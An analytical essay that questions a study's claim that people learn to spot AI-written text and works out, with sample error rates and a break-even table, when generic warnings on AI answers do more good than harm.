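*Eroding the Truth-Default* claims that repeated exposure to AI-generated text trains people to detect it. In the study, 154 people rated about six news fragments each, for a total of 918 ratings, on a scale from 0 (definitely written by a human) to 1 (definitely written by a machine). Average scores fell early in the session, which the researchers interpret as learning.

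A falling score only means that people increasingly thought a human had written the text. If people were learning, scores would rise for machine-written fragments and fall for human-written ones, but the reported trend doesn't separate the two. Participants' average ratings of human and AI text did not differ significantly. People who said they were familiar with fake news did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.35), but the study did not assign that familiarity, so the correlation may reflect education or interest.

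Even a real improvement in recognizing machine-written text would be of little use to someone asking an AI about the Louvre. They already know a machine wrote the answer and need to know whether it is true.

### Two errors avoided, nine good answers lost

Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and on how much harm comes from accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Suppose 10 out of 100 answers are wrong. Without a warning, a user accepts 70 per cent of the wrong answers and 90 per cent of the right ones, or 7 wrong and 81 right. If a warning cuts these rates to 50 and 80 per cent, the user accepts 5 wrong answers and 72 right ones.

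The user avoids two errors but rejects nine additional correct answers. The warning makes the user more suspicious but hardly any better at telling correct answers from wrong ones (*d′* rises from 0.76 to 0.84).

The table keeps the warning's effects the same and changes only the error rate. The last column shows how many times worse accepting a wrong answer must be than rejecting a right one before the warning does more good than harm.

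| Wrong answers per 100 | Errors avoided | Extra correct answers rejected | Break-even harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 45 | 9 | 5.5 | 0.6 |

If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one are equally harmful, the warning does more good than harm only when more than a third of the answers are wrong. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, two-thirds of the answers were wrong.

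The harm ratio varies widely between questions. Suppose a user who doubts an answer about the Louvre spends a minute checking the museum's website, while a user who believes a wrong answer wastes three hours on a trip across Paris. The ratio is 180, so the warning is worth having even if only one answer in 100 is wrong. Now suppose someone with chest pain asks whether to go to hospital. Rejecting a correct "yes" could be as dangerous as accepting a wrong "no", so the ratio is close to 1, and the warning would do harm at most realistic error rates.

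What people do after rejecting an answer therefore matters as much as how many answers they reject. People who check will still get most of the nine correct answers, only later, while people who give up or guess will lose them.

Better targeting also improves the trade-off. With the perfectly placed expressions of uncertainty in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a user facing 10 wrong answers in 100 would avoid 2.5 errors and reject 4.5 additional correct answers, if the small drop for correct turns was real. The break-even ratio would be 1.8 rejected correct answers per avoided error, instead of 4.5.

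A general warning, by contrast, becomes less useful as models improve, unless its effects on users change too. The user in the example loses 4.5 correct answers for every error avoided when 10 answers in 100 are wrong, but nearly 50 when only one in 100 is wrong.
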